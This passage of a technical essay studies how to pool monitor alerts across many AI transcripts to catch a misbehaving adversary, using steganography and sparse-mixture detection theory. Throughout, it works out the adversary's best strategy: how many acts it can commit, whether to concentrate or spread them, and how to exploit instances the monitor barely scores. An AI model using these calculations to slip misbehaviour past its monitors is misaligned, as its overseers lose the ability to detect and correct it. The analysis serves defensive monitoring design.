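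A more cautious adversary can misbehave much less. If it accepts only a 10% chance of an alarm, it can commit about 7 acts in 10,000 transcripts and 74 in a million. The adversary can misbehave more if the company tolerates fewer false alarms. In the pool of 10,000, lowering the false-alarm rate α from 5% to 0.1% raises the adversary's best number of acts from 30 to about 50 and the expected number that survive from 17 to about 38.

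The adversary's best number of acts is proportional to 1/√χ², so a better monitor lowers it. If the monitor alerted on only 0.1% of harmless transcripts and still on half the harmful ones, χ² would rise to about 249, and the adversary's best number of acts in a million transcripts would drop from 297 to about 93.

Using the scores themselves, rather than just counting alerts, should also help. For normal scores and acts of strength μ, χ² = exp(μ²) − 1, which is about 227 when μ is 2.33. This suggests that the ideal likelihood-ratio test would limit the adversary to about a third as many acts as counting alerts does. However, the expansion behind the formula is accurate only if ε × L(x) is small for the scores that contribute most to χ². Here these are around 4.7, where L(x) is about 3,400, so ε would have to be far below 1 in 3,400. At the rates in the first two rows of the table, the gain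 from using the scores is smaller than the formula suggests.

### When the law fails

The derivation assumes that χ² is finite. If some harmful instances produce a score that harmless ones never produce, L(x) is infinite at that score, and a single occurrence proves misbehaviour in a pool of any size. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (2015) excludes this case by assumption. Suppose one harmful transcript in ten contains an unmistakable sign, such as a working password that no harmless transcript could include. The adversary then escapes detection after k acts with probability 0.9ᵏ. If its acts count only when it escapes, the expected number that count is k × 0.9ᵏ, which peaks at about 3.5 when k is 9 or 10. A larger pool doesn't raise this maximum.

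The same work also shows that harm can grow faster than the number of acts. If the receiver can recognise some acts with certainty and the warden cannot, the hidden message can grow as √n log n while the number of acts still grows as √n. This is because each act's position among the n places also carries information, and a longer sequence has more positions.

An adversary can hide much more when the background is uncertain. In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) studied messages hidden in n bits sent over a channel that flips bits at random. The hidden message can have a length of order √n when everyone knows the exact share of flipped bits, but its length can grow in proportion to n when everyone knows only that the share lies in an interval.

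More data shrinks the random variation in the alert rate but does not reduce uncertainty about the true rate of alerts on harmless transcripts. Suppose that rate is 1%, but the company knows only that it is at most 1.1%. In a million transcripts, the company must allow for 11,000 harmless alerts plus random variation, so it sets the threshold at about 11,170. An adversary that commits 2,000 acts raises the expected total from 10,000 to 10,980, and the chance of an alarm is only about 3%. If the company knew the rate was exactly 1%, a total of 10,980 would be almost ten standard deviations above the expected 10,000. With a hundred million transcripts, the adversary could hide 200,000 acts in the gap between 1% and 1.1%.

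A third party can create this uncertainty without meaning to help. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) adds a jammer that transmits noise without knowing whether the sender is active. Earlier work had found that an uncertain noise level lets the sender hide a number of bits proportional to n from a warden who only measures power. Sobers and colleagues proved that, with the jammer present, the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to n even from a warden with the best possible detector.

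The square-root law also has a loophole for an adversary with more than one way to misbehave. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) show in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* that the law holds for a channel with a finite set of signals, provided that the output during silence is not a mixture of the outputs from the other signals. Suppose one kind of harmful transcript triggers an alert half the time and another kind never does. If the adversary uses the first kind 2% of the time and the second kind 98% of the time, it misbehaves in every transcript, but exactly 1% of them trigger alerts, so the expected number of alerts does not change. A company that looked only for too many alerts would also miss an adversary that used only the second kind, although an unusually low count would reveal it.

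Che and colleagues recommend taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt" as a general claim about hidden messages, because some models allow a message that grows in proportion to n. They attribute the disagreement to different views of which hiding methods are realistic. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) adds the example of hiding messages in the timing of a queue, where a sender and receiver with a long enough secret key can communicate at a constant rate. The law can still hold when the warden has extra information in its favour, a case studied in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026).

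### Messages hidden in many pictures

So far each act has had a fixed strength. The hider in Ker's study can trade strength against number. The hider has N pictures of equal capacity and fills a share p of the capacity in a share r of the pictures. The message takes up a fixed share B of the total capacity, so

rp = B.

Here r is the misbehaviour rate and p determines the strength of each act. With 1,000 pictures and B = 1%, the hider can fill 10 pictures completely, fill 1% of every picture, or choose something in between. The warden's detector estimates how full each picture is. Ker assumes that hiding data shifts the estimate by p and leaves the random error unchanged.

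Consider first a warden who counts positive estimates. Half of all clean pictures have one by chance. If Ψ(p) is the probability that a picture filled to p has a positive estimate, the expected excess is

rN(Ψ(p) − ½) = NB × (Ψ(p) − ½)/p.

A picture can count only once, however full it is, so the excess of positive estimates falls as p rises. Ker found that a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails and a scale of about 0.01 describes the estimation errors well. Under this curve, 10 full pictures among 1,000 add 5 positive estimates, or a third of a standard deviation. Spreading the same message over all 1,000 pictures adds about 289, or 18 standard deviations. Concentrating the message in a few pictures therefore works best against a detector that counts positive estimates.

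The expected average is rp = B however the hider divides the message, as with the sum test in material accountancy. But Ker's detector had such heavy tails that the fitted curve had infinite variance, and a single extreme estimate could dominate the average. The error in the average therefore shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. With the curve fitted to the photographs in the experiments, the amount of data that can be hidden from the average grows as about N^0.62, so a hundred times as many photographs can conceal about 17 times as much data, rather than the 10 times that √N growth would give.

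With the likelihood ratio, the best plan depends on the size of the message. For small B, Ker's expression for the expected log-likelihood ratio is

(NB²/2) × χ²(p)/p²,

where χ²(p) compares pictures filled to p with clean ones. This is the total from the square-root law, nε²χ²/2, with r = B/p in place of ε. Under Ker's conditions, χ²(p)/p² increases with p, so the hider should make p as small as possible and spread the message over every picture.

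For larger B, filling pictures completely leaves less evidence than spreading the message evenly. When a full picture stands out clearly, its contribution to the evidence grows only with the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The evidence from filling pictures is then roughly proportional to B, because twice the message needs twice the pictures, while the evidence from spreading evenly is proportional to B². In Ker's numerical results, the best plan switches directly from spreading evenly to filling pictures completely, with no intermediate plan. For the error curve that Ker uses as an illustration, comparing the two amounts of evidence puts the switch near B = 0.0014.

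The jump depends on the heavy tails. If the errors were normal, spreading the misbehaviour evenly would leave the least evidence for every B. Even spreading shifts the normal curve to a new mean without changing its shape, and among all distributions with that mean, the shifted curve has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original.

In the trials on 14,000 photographs, Ker hid data in the last bit of the pixel values. The trials covered pools of 10 to 4,000 pictures, three message sizes (1%, 0.3% and 0.1% of capacity) and up to 11 ways of dividing each message. Ker repeated each combination 1,000 times and measured the false-alarm probability at the threshold that catches half of the cases with hidden data. For a single picture, this probability was about 1 in 5,000 even when the picture was filled to capacity.

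None of the rules could detect a 0.3% message in 10 pictures or a 0.1% message in 100. Detection was possible but unreliable for 1% in 10 pictures, 0.3% in 100 and 0.1% in 1,000, and improved quickly as the pool grew further. As the square-root law predicts, NB² is nearly the same in these three cases (about 0.001).

Averaging generally did best at the pool sizes tested, but the likelihood ratio looked likely to overtake it in larger pools. Counting positive estimates worked well only against hiders who spread their message widely. At the smallest message size, spreading the message had begun to look attractive against the likelihood ratio, but concentrating it still worked better.

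In 2006, Ker calculated a square-root limit only for particular pooling rules. *A Capacity Result for Batch Steganography* (2007) proves it more generally. For N pictures of equal capacity, if the message grows faster than √N, some way of pooling the evidence makes both kinds of error as small as the warden likes. If it grows more slowly, the hider can make every way of pooling nearly useless.

The survey *Steganographer Identification* (2019) concludes from the early theory that the best plan is probably one of the two extremes, but adds that nobody could confirm this without practical detectors.

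### When some pictures barely react

Modern detectors do not behave as Ker assumed. Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2021), in *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, measured how a detector's score for a picture changes as more data is hidden in it. The score soon climbs steeply for smooth pictures, but for some complex ones it hardly moves even when the picture is nearly full. A hider with a similar detector can find these complex pictures and put most of the message in them. With two pictures, for example, it may be safer to hide 0.6 bits per pixel in one than 0.3 in each.

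The warden can adapt as well. Yousfi and colleagues found that rules that weighted each picture based on how much data the hider would probably put there did clearly better than a plain average, while using only the largest score did very badly. The warden had to guess the amounts from pictures that might already contain hidden data, but this reduced accuracy only slightly.

*Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes a zero-sum game between a hider, who divides a message among pictures, and a warden, who weights the pictures' scores. The game has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and a simple version shows why. Suppose each unit of the message raises the score of picture i by bᵢ, and the scores have equal, independent, normal errors. If the warden gives each score the weight 1/bᵢ, every unit adds exactly 1 to the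 weighted sum wherever the hider puts it. If the hider puts an amount proportional to 1/bᵢ² in each picture, the scores rise in proportion to 1/bᵢ, which makes the warden's weights the best possible. The proof for material accountancy has the same two steps.

Suppose a hider splits a message of 4 units between two pictures. Each unit raises the detector's score by b = 1 in the first picture and b = ½ in the second, and each score has a standard deviation of 1. In equilibrium the hider puts 0.8 units in the first picture and 3.2 in the second, and the warden uses a weighted sum of the scores. This guarantees the warden a detection probability of about 56% at a false-alarm rate of α = 5%. A plain sum guarantees only 41%, because the hider would put the whole message in the second picture. If b were the same for both pictures, the hider would split the message evenly in equilibrium and the warden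 would use a plain sum.

All this requires the warden to know how strongly each picture reacts. It also ignores the limit on how much data a picture can hold, so a real hider may have to use more pictures.

**Sending at a steady rate.** A hider who sends a fixed amount per picture exceeds the limit set by the square-root law, so the warden will eventually detect the hidden data. Spreading each message over a small group of pictures can still help the hider at first. In *Observing Bag Gain in JPEG Batch Steganography*, Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich hid data at a steady rate in compressed photographs and pooled the scores within each group. Detection was often weakest for groups of 2 to 8 pictures. Compared with single pictures, the best group size lowered a weighted measure of accuracy, on which 1 is perfect, by up to 0.065. Larger groups were easier to detect.

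Dworetzky and Fridrich, in *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography*, reproduce this pattern with a model that has only two kinds of picture, those that react and those that hardly react. If 30% of pictures hardly react, a single random picture is a good hiding place 30% of the time, but a group of eight contains at least one good hiding place about 94% of the time. Once nearly every group has one, adding more pictures mainly gives the warden more evidence. If good hiding places are very rare, the model predicts that detection first gets easier as groups grow, and tests on real photographs confirmed this.

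**Choosing the pictures.** *How to Form Bags in Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2024) found that a moderate bias towards difficult pictures helps the hider, even against a warden who knows about it. Yousfi and colleagues had argued that the hider must select pictures at random, because the warden would notice an unusual selection. In the 2024 paper's model, a hider has a message that would completely fill 15 pictures and wants to keep the detection probability at 1% or less. This takes 46 pictures with random selection and 34 with the best biased selection. In experiments with real pictures and neural-network detectors, the saving was 20–30% for smaller messages and reached 30–50% for larger ones. Too strong a bias would expose the hider, since the warden also knows how common difficult pictures normally are.

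In *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*, Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024) let a hider use the warden's detector to choose where to put the data. At a constant level of detectability, the message grew faster than the square root of the number of pictures, n. It grew as n^0.85 over tens of thousands of pictures.

The faster growth comes from the pictures with the weakest reactions. Suppose the share of pictures whose squared reaction is below x is proportional to x^β when x is small. A greedy hider fills the k pictures, out of n, with the weakest reactions. Their squared reactions are at most of order (k/n)^(1/β), and their sum is of order k(k/n)^(1/β). Keeping this sum constant gives k ∝ n^(1/(1+β)), which grows faster than √n whenever β is below 1. Dworetzky and Fridrich measured β for four detectors and found values between 0.33 and 0.47. With these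 values, the formula gives exponents of 0.68 to 0.75, and the exponents for greedy hiders in simulations were 0.72 to 0.76.

In a second set of simulations, the two sides had different detectors. SRNet and Xu2 are neural networks, and SRM is an older and weaker detector. Pools ranged from 16 to 4,096 pictures. The "even-shift" hider tries to move every picture's score by the same amount and fills any picture whose score cannot move that far. The last column shows how much more data a hider could conceal in a hundred times as many pictures.

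| Hider | Hider's detector | Warden's detector | Exponent | Gain from 100 times the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-shift | Xu2 | Xu2 | 0.85 | 50 times |
| Greedy | Xu2 | Xu2 | 0.74 | 30 times |
| Even-shift | SRM | SRNet | 0.50 | 10 times |
| Greedy | SRM | Xu2 | 0.13 | 1.8 times |

The greedy hider in the bottom row fills the pictures that a poor detector rates as safe, and would do better by spreading the message evenly. Dworetzky and Fridrich advise the warden to keep its detector secret and to make it different from the hider's. A different detector slightly slowed the growth of the greedy hider's message, even when it was weaker. But at any given pool size, a weak detector lets more data through. When both sides used SRM, the even-shift hider could conceal about three times as much as when both used SRNet.

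These exponents don't contradict the derivation of the square-root law, because the derivation assumes that every act has the same χ². As the pool grows, the hider can find pictures with an ever smaller χ², so the constant in the law shrinks. The exponents describe particular detectors on one collection of pictures, and the curves for different detectors had begun to bend downwards in the largest pools. An adversary facing another monitor could benefit from a larger pool if misbehaviour barely changes the score in some instances and the adversary can recognise them.

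### A few strong acts or many weak ones?

The adversary's best reply to a fusion rule can change with a single setting. For the two earlier ways of adding a total strength of 300 to a pool of 10,000 normal scores, the detection probabilities with α at 5% are as follows.

| Fusion rule | 10,000 acts of strength 0.03 | 50 acts of strength 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 91% | 91% |
| Number of scores above 0 | 77% | 13% |
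| Number of scores above 2.33 | 21% | over 99% |
| Largest score | 6% | over 99% |

Ker's advice to concentrate applies to a count with its cut-off in the middle of the harmless scores. There, a strong act wastes most of its strength on an alert that a much weaker act could have caused. With a cut-off at 2.33, faint acts rarely trigger anything, and the adversary should spread its misbehaviour evenly. The worst plan against this second count is to use acts of strength 3.3 or so, just enough to pass the cut-off most of the time. About 91 such acts would cause 75 extra alerts, compared with 8 for the faint ones. (If a defender can also choose the cut-off to suit the adversary's plan, the choice of cut-off becomes a game of its own.)

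A defender who knows how the adversary divides its misbehaviour can use the best rule for that division. Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019), in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They hid messages in pools of 2 to 200 compressed pictures, using six methods of dividing a message among the pictures, at an average of 0.1 bits per coefficient (one of the numbers that a compressed picture stores). One defender knew which method was in use and had a fusion rule trained for each. Another did not know the method and used a single rule trained on examples of all six. All the rules worked from a smoothed histogram of the scores in the pool, so they could respond to a few extreme scores or to a slight shift in many.

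The single rule's error rate was about 2 percentage points lower than that of the average score or the largest score, and only about 0.8 points higher than that of rules designed with knowledge of the hiding method. Filling a few randomly chosen pictures with data was the easiest method to detect, with almost no errors in pools of 10 or more. The hardest method divided the data so that all the pictures would be equally detectable under a statistical model of pictures, and it stayed hard to detect until pools reached about 100 pictures.

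Concentrating the message in a few pictures therefore did worst in these tests, although it had been the best plan against the likelihood ratio in Ker's. The warden in the later tests had a stronger detector and a rule trained to recognise a few full pictures. The warden also trained on the same message rate and six methods that the hider used, an advantage that a real defender may lack. Zakaria and colleagues left open how well such a rule works against a method that was not in its training.

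## Which way of combining alerts works when the rate is unknown?

The defender in the tests by Zakaria and colleagues had trained on every method the hider used, but a defender facing a new adversary may know only how harmless instances score. The table lists five fusion rules and the misbehaviour that defeats each one. K(q) is the number of p-values at or below q, ε₀ is a guessed rate, and L₀ is the likelihood ratio at a guessed strength.

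| Fusion rule | Raise an alarm when this is large | Defeated by |
|---|---|---|
| Sum test | x₁ + … + xₙ | Far fewer than √n acts, unless each is enormous |
| Largest score | the highest xᵢ | Many acts, each too weak to stand out |
| Number of alerts | K(q) for one fixed q | Acts too weak to pass the cut-off, or too few to show among the harmless alerts |
| Tuned likelihood ratio | ∏ [(1 − ε₀) + ε₀L₀(xᵢ)] | Rates and strengths far from the guess |
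| Higher criticism | the highest value of (K(q) − nq)/√(nq(1 − q)) over all q up to ½ | Only acts that are nearly undetectable by any rule, if the pool is very large |

The tuned likelihood ratio can lose almost all its ability to detect misbehaviour if the defender guesses wrong about the number and strength of the acts. Suppose a defender with a million normally distributed scores tunes it to 10 acts of strength 5. A score then has to reach about 4.8 to have much effect on the ratio. If the adversary commits 10,000 acts of strength 0.3, an average of 0.8 harmless instances score that high, and the acts add only 0.03. The sum test would detect this misbehaviour 91% of the time. If the defender instead tunes the ratio to 10,000 acts of strength 0.3 and the adversary commits 10 acts of strength 6, the ratio detects the misbehaviour about 7% of the time, although a test on the largest score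 would almost certainly detect it.

Donoho and Jin report that trying every rate and strength and keeping the best-fitting combination works badly, because the best-fitting ratio grows without limit as the pool grows, even when every instance is harmless. The statistician Yuri Ingster avoided this problem by maximising over a finite list of guesses that lengthens with the pool. Donoho and Jin consider his method a complete solution in principle, but a delicate one that relies heavily on the scores being normally distributed.

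### The detection boundary

To compare the rules across all rates, statisticians use a model called the *sparse mixture*. Each score comes from the standard normal curve with probability 1 − ε and from the same curve shifted by μ with probability ε. The rate and strength depend on the size of the pool:

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n),

where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β means rarer misbehaviour. In a pool of a million, β = ½ corresponds to 1,000 acts, β = ⅔ to 100 and β = 1 to a single act. The number r measures strength against the background, since the largest of n harmless scores is usually near √(2 log n), which is 5.26 for a million. An act with r = 1 is therefore about as strong as the most extreme harmless score.

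Ingster showed in 1997 that a sharp line divides the detectable combinations from the undetectable ones:

- r = β − ½ for β between ½ and ¾,
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between ¾ and 1.

This is the *detection boundary*. Above it, a likelihood ratio test that uses the true rate and strength has probabilities of both kinds of error that go to 0 as n grows. Below it, the two error probabilities of every rule add up to 1 in the limit, which is no better than guessing.

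Both branches follow from asking which cut-off shows the misbehaviour best. With k = εn acts and a cut-off at t, about k·exp(−(t − μ)²/2) acts pass, ignoring factors that change slowly. The harmless alerts number about n·exp(−t²/2) and vary by the square root of that. In standard deviations, the excess is therefore about

(k/√n) · exp(t²/4 − (t − μ)²/2).

The excess is largest at the cut-off t = 2μ, twice the strength of the acts. Few acts score that high, but harmless scores become rare even faster. The excess there is (k/√n)·exp(μ²/2), or n^(½ − β + r), which grows with the pool exactly when r exceeds β − ½. The first branch is therefore the square-root law adjusted for the strength of the acts.

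The calculation assumes that some harmless scores lie beyond 2μ. Once r passes ¼, 2μ is larger than √(2 log n), and usually no scores lie beyond it. The best cut-off is then √(2 log n), where a handful of scores is enough to reveal misbehaviour. The defender needs at least one act to score above this cut-off, and the expected number that do is n^(1 − β − (1 − √r)²). Setting the exponent to zero gives the second branch.

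This also explains why the largest score is optimal only for β of ¾ or more. Its boundary is r = (1 − √(1 − β))² at every β, because it works only if a harmful act scores higher than every harmless one. When β is below ¾, the evidence is an excess of moderately high scores around 2μ, and the very highest scores come mostly from harmless acts.

For β below ½, the *dense* case, the number of acts exceeds √n, and they can be detected even when each is fainter than one standard deviation. They shift the sum by kμ/√n standard deviations, so the boundary is at μ = n^(β − ½), or 0.1 for 10,000 acts in a million. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) proves that a standardised sum reaches this boundary but fails badly when misbehaviour is sparser, where it needs μ to grow as a power of n. Donoho and Jin prove that Fisher's method, which adds the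 logarithms of the p-values, also fails for β above ½ unless the acts are stronger than √(2 log n).

The next table gives boundary strengths in a pool of a million. For comparison, the last column gives the strength at which the sum moves by one standard deviation.

| Acts | β | Higher criticism | Largest score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 2.15 | 2.22 | 10 |
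| 32 | 0.75 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 1,000 |

The figures for higher criticism and the largest score are asymptotic. They describe where detection starts to become possible as pools grow without limit, and a million scores is still far from that limit. At the boundary strength of 1.18, 500 acts shift the ideal likelihood ratio by only about 0.9 standard deviations, so a test at α = 5% detects them about 22% of the time. Detecting them 90% of the time requires a strength of about 1.9.

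Procedures that control the *false discovery rate* are a popular way to choose which instances to investigate. They flag as many instances as possible while limiting the expected share of false alerts among them. Donoho and Jin prove that raising an alarm whenever such a procedure flags anything has the same boundary as using the largest score. Between the two boundaries, a defender can learn that something is wrong in the pool but can't draw up a reliable list of suspects.

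### Higher criticism

Donoho and Jin's higher criticism applies Tukey's measure of excess alerts at every cut-off and keeps the largest result. It takes five steps.

1. Turn each score into a p-value.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest: p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎, and so on.
3. Use each p₍ᵢ₎ in the lower half of the list as a cut-off. Exactly i instances pass it, and np₍ᵢ₎ would be expected to pass if all were harmless.
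4. Compute the excess, zᵢ = (i − np₍ᵢ₎)/√(np₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
5. Raise an alarm if the largest zᵢ passes a threshold.

Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, including 1,000 acts of misbehavior with strength 2.04. At a cut-off of 3.5, harmless instances alone produce about 233 alerts, with a standard deviation of 15. The acts raise the expected total to about 304, which is 4.7 standard deviations higher, while the sum of all the scores rises by only 2 standard deviations. Most of the alerts still come from harmless instances, so an alarm based on the number of alerts is weak evidence about any single instance.

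Taking the highest of half a million values causes fewer false alarms than one might expect, because neighbouring cut-offs count almost the same scores and so their excesses rise and fall together. In harmless pools the highest excess grows very slowly, as √(2 log log n). *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (Qiu, 2025) quotes a more exact limit law for independent normal scores. For α = 5%, this law gives a threshold of about 3.25 for a million scores and 3.47 for a million million, compared with 1.64 for a single cut-off fixed in advance.

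Any excess that grows as a power of n eventually passes such a threshold, so higher criticism detects everything above the boundary without needing β or r as inputs. Donoho and Jin prove this for the sparse case. Kou and Walther (2019), in *Large-Scale inference with block structure*, note in their review that it also holds in the dense case.

Detection can require a very large number of scores, even well above the boundary. Donoho and Jin give the example of β = ½ and r = 0.05, which means 1,000 acts of strength 1.18 among a million scores. By their approximation, the expected excess at the best cut-off is 1.64, while the highest excess in a harmless pool is around 2.29. With ten billion scores the two figures are 2.29 and 2.50, so the expected excess is still lower than what noise alone can produce.

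The smallest p-value causes a separate problem because, in a harmless pool, it is occasionally tiny by luck, and dividing by the square root of a tiny number makes z₁ very large. The chance that z₁ exceeds a large value t is about 1/t², so the defender would need a threshold above 30 to keep false alarms at 0.1%. Donoho and Jin recommend a variant, HC⁺, that uses only p-values above 1/n as cut-offs, which removes most of these chance large values.

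With that repair, HC⁺ could miss a single act by an adversary, whatever its strength. An act with a p-value far below 1/n still counts towards the rank of every later p-value, but it adds at most 1 to any excess. A defender who uses HC⁺ should therefore also test the largest score separately. This is consistent with Qiu's analysis, in which leaving out the smallest cut-offs severely reduces power against very rare misbehaviour, while leaving out the largest ones only slightly reduces power against moderately rare misbehaviour.

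### Splitting the false-alarm budget

A defender can get much of the same protection with simpler tools. The defender chooses a grid of rates, picks a test that suits each one, and divides the allowed false-alarm probability, α, equally among the tests. The overall false-alarm probability cannot exceed α, however strongly the tests depend on one another, because the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is at most the sum of their separate chances.

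Twenty rates are enough for a pool of a million if each is double the one before, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With α = 5%, each of the 20 tests gets 0.25%, which raises its cut-off from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations. A finer grid raises the cut-off only a little more, to 3.29 with 100 rates and 3.89 with 1,000.

A concrete version uses the largest score for the lowest rates, the sum for the highest, and 18 counts of alerts for the rates in between. The cut-offs for these counts are set so that harmless instances produce 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 262,144 alerts on average. For the smallest counts, the defender should compute the threshold from the binomial distribution, because the normal curve understates the chance of a high count. The table compares this list with three single rules in a pool of a million, all with α of about 5%. Each figure for the list is a lower bound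 because it counts only one of the 20 tests.

| Misbehaviour | Sum | Largest score | Scores above 3 | List of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 acts of strength 0.3 | 91% | 5% | 14% | at least 58% |
| 500 acts of strength 2.5 | 35% | 71% | 99% | at least 98% |
| 1 act of strength 7 | 5% | 96% | 5% | at least 87% |

Each rule in the table, used alone, does little better than chance in at least one row, but the list has no such row. Sharing the budget does the most harm in the top row, where the sum test loses 33 points. The largest-score rule loses the least, because its threshold only rises from 5.32 to 5.85.

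The loss from not knowing the rate is also small when measured in strength. To keep a 95% detection probability, the misbehaviour must shift the right test by 4.45 standard deviations instead of 3.29. The ideal test's shift grows exponentially with the square of μ, the strength of each act, so for 500 acts in a million, raising μ from about 1.95 to 2.10 makes up the difference.

The loss from splitting the budget across rates looks larger when harm adds up. In the earlier pool of 10,000 transcripts, the adversary did best with about 30 acts, and 17 survived on average. If the company's count of alerts had only a twentieth of the 5% budget and no other test helped, the adversary would do best with 45 acts, and about 32 would survive. A defender who has good reason to rule out some rates should therefore leave them off the list. That reason must be a limit on the adversary's options, such as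 a minimum amount it needs to take.

The shares don't have to be equal either. If one blatant act would be a catastrophe but many faint ones would only be a nuisance, the test on the largest score can get 4% and the other 19 tests can split the remaining 1%.

### Berk-Jones and pools of realistic size

Higher criticism treats the number of alerts as if it followed a normal curve, even where only one or two alerts are expected. The *Berk-Jones* statistic, from 1979, corrects this by measuring how improbable each count is under the binomial distribution. For every rank i at which p₍ᵢ₎ is below i/n, it computes

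i log( i / (np₍ᵢ₎) ) + (n − i) log( (1 − i/n) / (1 − p₍ᵢ₎) )

and keeps the highest value.

Higher criticism and Berk-Jones can rank the same two events in opposite orders. Suppose that in one pool of a million scores, the smallest p-value is 10⁻⁸, which is low enough to occur in only about 1% of harmless pools. In another pool of the same size, 60 scores pass a cut-off that 32 would be expected to pass, which happens by chance about 6 times in a million. Higher criticism gives the first event a value of 9.9 and the second 4.9, even though the first is far more common. Berk-Jones gives them 3.6 and 9.7.

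Higher criticism and Berk-Jones reach the same detection boundary. *Unification of Rare and Weak Detection Models using Moderate Deviations Analysis* (2021) also proves that higher criticism reaches the boundary in a much wider family of models, and that Berk-Jones does so in a narrower setting. The choice between them therefore depends on how they perform in finite pools, where the evidence is mixed.

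Donoho and Jin argued that higher criticism is better than Berk-Jones in important ways, because in part of the detectable region its statistic grows faster with n. *Higher criticism: p-values and criticism* (2014) disputes this with numerical examples in which Berk-Jones has more power over a broad range of pool sizes. It traces the weakness of higher criticism to the normal approximation and finds that the loss of power is considerable unless very few acts are present, and very severe when α is small. The loss at small α matters for monitoring because a company that checks a new pool every day cannot accept a 5% false-alarm probability.

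*Distributions and Statistical Power of Optimal Signal-Detection Methods In Finite Cases* (2017) calculates the power of these tests for finite pools and finds that higher criticism is best when misbehaviour is rare, while Berk-Jones is more robust across different patterns. *Ensemble methods for testing a global null* (2023) describes the same split between extremely and moderately sparse misbehaviour, but adds that no test is clearly best for pools that are not large. If the adversary picks the pattern after learning the rule, robustness matters more than being the best test for one pattern. That favours Berk-Jones, or running several tests and using the largest score.

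Arias-Castro and Wang compared the HC⁺ variant of higher criticism and the standardised sum with the ideal likelihood ratio. They simulated pools of a million normal scores, with 200 repetitions at each setting and α at 5%. With about 63,000 acts, the standardised sum closely matched the likelihood ratio and higher criticism did slightly worse. With about 250 acts, the sum had little power. With 16 acts, higher criticism nearly equalled the likelihood ratio, even though the likelihood ratio used the exact rate and strength.

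Recent work has extended the theory but has not changed the boundary. Qiu derives the distribution of higher criticism in harmless pools for dependent scores and for *t*-statistics, which have heavier tails than normal scores. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) finds the same boundary in a limiting case of sorting items into classes when only a few of many measured features are informative. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) studies audits that test whether a language model has trained on the questions used to evaluate it. It relies on the classical results for sparse mixtures and claims no new boundary.

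### When scores are not normal and acts are not equal

Real misbehaviour shifts some scores more than others. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, let the harmful scores follow almost any distribution but assume the harmless ones are normally distributed. They derive the boundary from the likelihood ratio at high quantiles of the harmless scores, and prove that higher criticism reaches it even when the distribution of the harmful scores is unknown. They also give a boundary for harmless scores that aren't normally distributed. According to Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, Marc Ditzhaus later proved that higher criticism is optimal in that case too, under some technical conditions.

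Cai and Wu show that if the strength of each act is √(2 log n) times a random number with a fixed distribution, the boundary depends only on the largest value that number can take. Mixing in weaker acts therefore doesn't help an adversary hide the strong ones. An adversary that can hide some acts at a given strength could, to this order of accuracy, have given all its acts that strength.

Harmful acts can also be detected if they make scores more variable without changing the average. If harmful scores have the same mean as harmless ones but twice the standard deviation, the boundary in Cai and Wu's formula is β = ¾, or about 32 harmful acts in a pool of a million.

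*Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) finds that when the strengths of the acts vary with a normal or heavier-tailed distribution, the largest score has power similar to higher criticism for every β above ½. Such a distribution includes a few very strong acts, which the largest score can detect. A careful adversary would avoid them by keeping its acts equally strong, and higher criticism would then regain its advantage.

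Heavy tails in the *harmless* scores have the opposite effect. Donoho and Jin work out the case of double-exponential scores, where extreme values are much more common than under the normal curve. With strength equal to r log n in the units of that distribution, higher criticism needs r above 2β − 1, while the largest score needs r above β. For 500 harmful acts in a million, that means a strength of about 1 standard deviation for higher criticism and 5.4 for the largest score. The best cut-off is also at μ instead of 2μ, because going further into the tail no longer makes harmful scores relatively more common.

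Plain higher criticism can fall short when **some instances supply more data than others**. A long transcript, for example, offers more chances to notice something than a short one. Chan (2023) studies this problem in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*. The p-values of uninformative instances are mostly noise, and they obscure the evidence from the rest. Chan's remedy is to compute higher criticism using only instances with at least a certain amount of data, repeat this for different minimums and keep the highest result.

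To illustrate the gain, suppose a million instances each supply a random number of yes-or-no readings, seven on average. Each reading is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" in a harmless instance and is always "no" in a harmful one. Chan's formulas then give a limit of about 57 harmful acts for plain higher criticism and 32 for the version with a minimum.

When several monitors score each instance, the defender first has to combine their scores into one number. Kotekal analyses a version of higher criticism that uses each instance's likelihood ratio as that number, and gives conditions under which the method is optimal at every detectable rate. The defender doesn't need to know the rate, but still needs the joint distribution of the scores for both harmless and harmful instances.

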